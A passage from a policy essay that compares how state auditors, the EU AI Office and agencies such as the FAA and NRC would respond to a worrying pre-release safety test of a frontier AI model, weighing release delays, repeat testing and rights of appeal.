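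**Licensed auditors.** In Illinois, where audits begin in 2028, the auditor might find the test results months after the release. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and, because the framework is vaguely worded, might well conclude that it had. The attorney general could read the report, and the public would get a summary. In California, the company might not have hired an auditor.

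**The European Union.** A company that had signed the code would have to send the AI Office a report by the day of release, so officials might not read about the result until the model was already available in Europe. Officials could then demand more information, run their own test and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The company could defend itself before the Commission and go to court. The public would probably hear about a formal order, but not about the informal talks the Commission prefers to hold first.

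FINRA offers little guidance here, because it seldom has to predict what a new product will do. The FAA and the NRC do have to, and they require a manufacturer or a utility to show that its design meets the safety requirements before anyone may use it. An unresolved question therefore normally causes a delay, whereas under most of the proposed AI regulators the release would go ahead. Hassabis's compulsory test is the clearest exception.

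Putting the burden on the developer has drawbacks. A laboratory that runs hundreds of tests will get some alarming results by chance, and a rule that stopped a release for every one of them would keep useful models from people for no good reason. It would also tempt companies to test less. A short, fixed delay for a second team to repeat the test would do much less harm than an open-ended one. With 500 attempts instead of 50, the plausible range for a success rate of 8 percent would be about 6 to 11 percent, which would settle how often the model helps. The biologists would still have to agree on whether such help matters outside the test.

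The right to appeal is lopsided too. Where the AI designs mention appeals, they protect a company that objects to a delay, but none lets anyone formally challenge the decision to release a model before it is released. The NRC, by contrast, lets people with a stake in a proposed reactor request a hearing before it gets a license. Few members of the public could contest a frontier model on technical grounds within two weeks, but an evaluator or a state attorney general could, if the law gave them the right and the company had to notify them in time.
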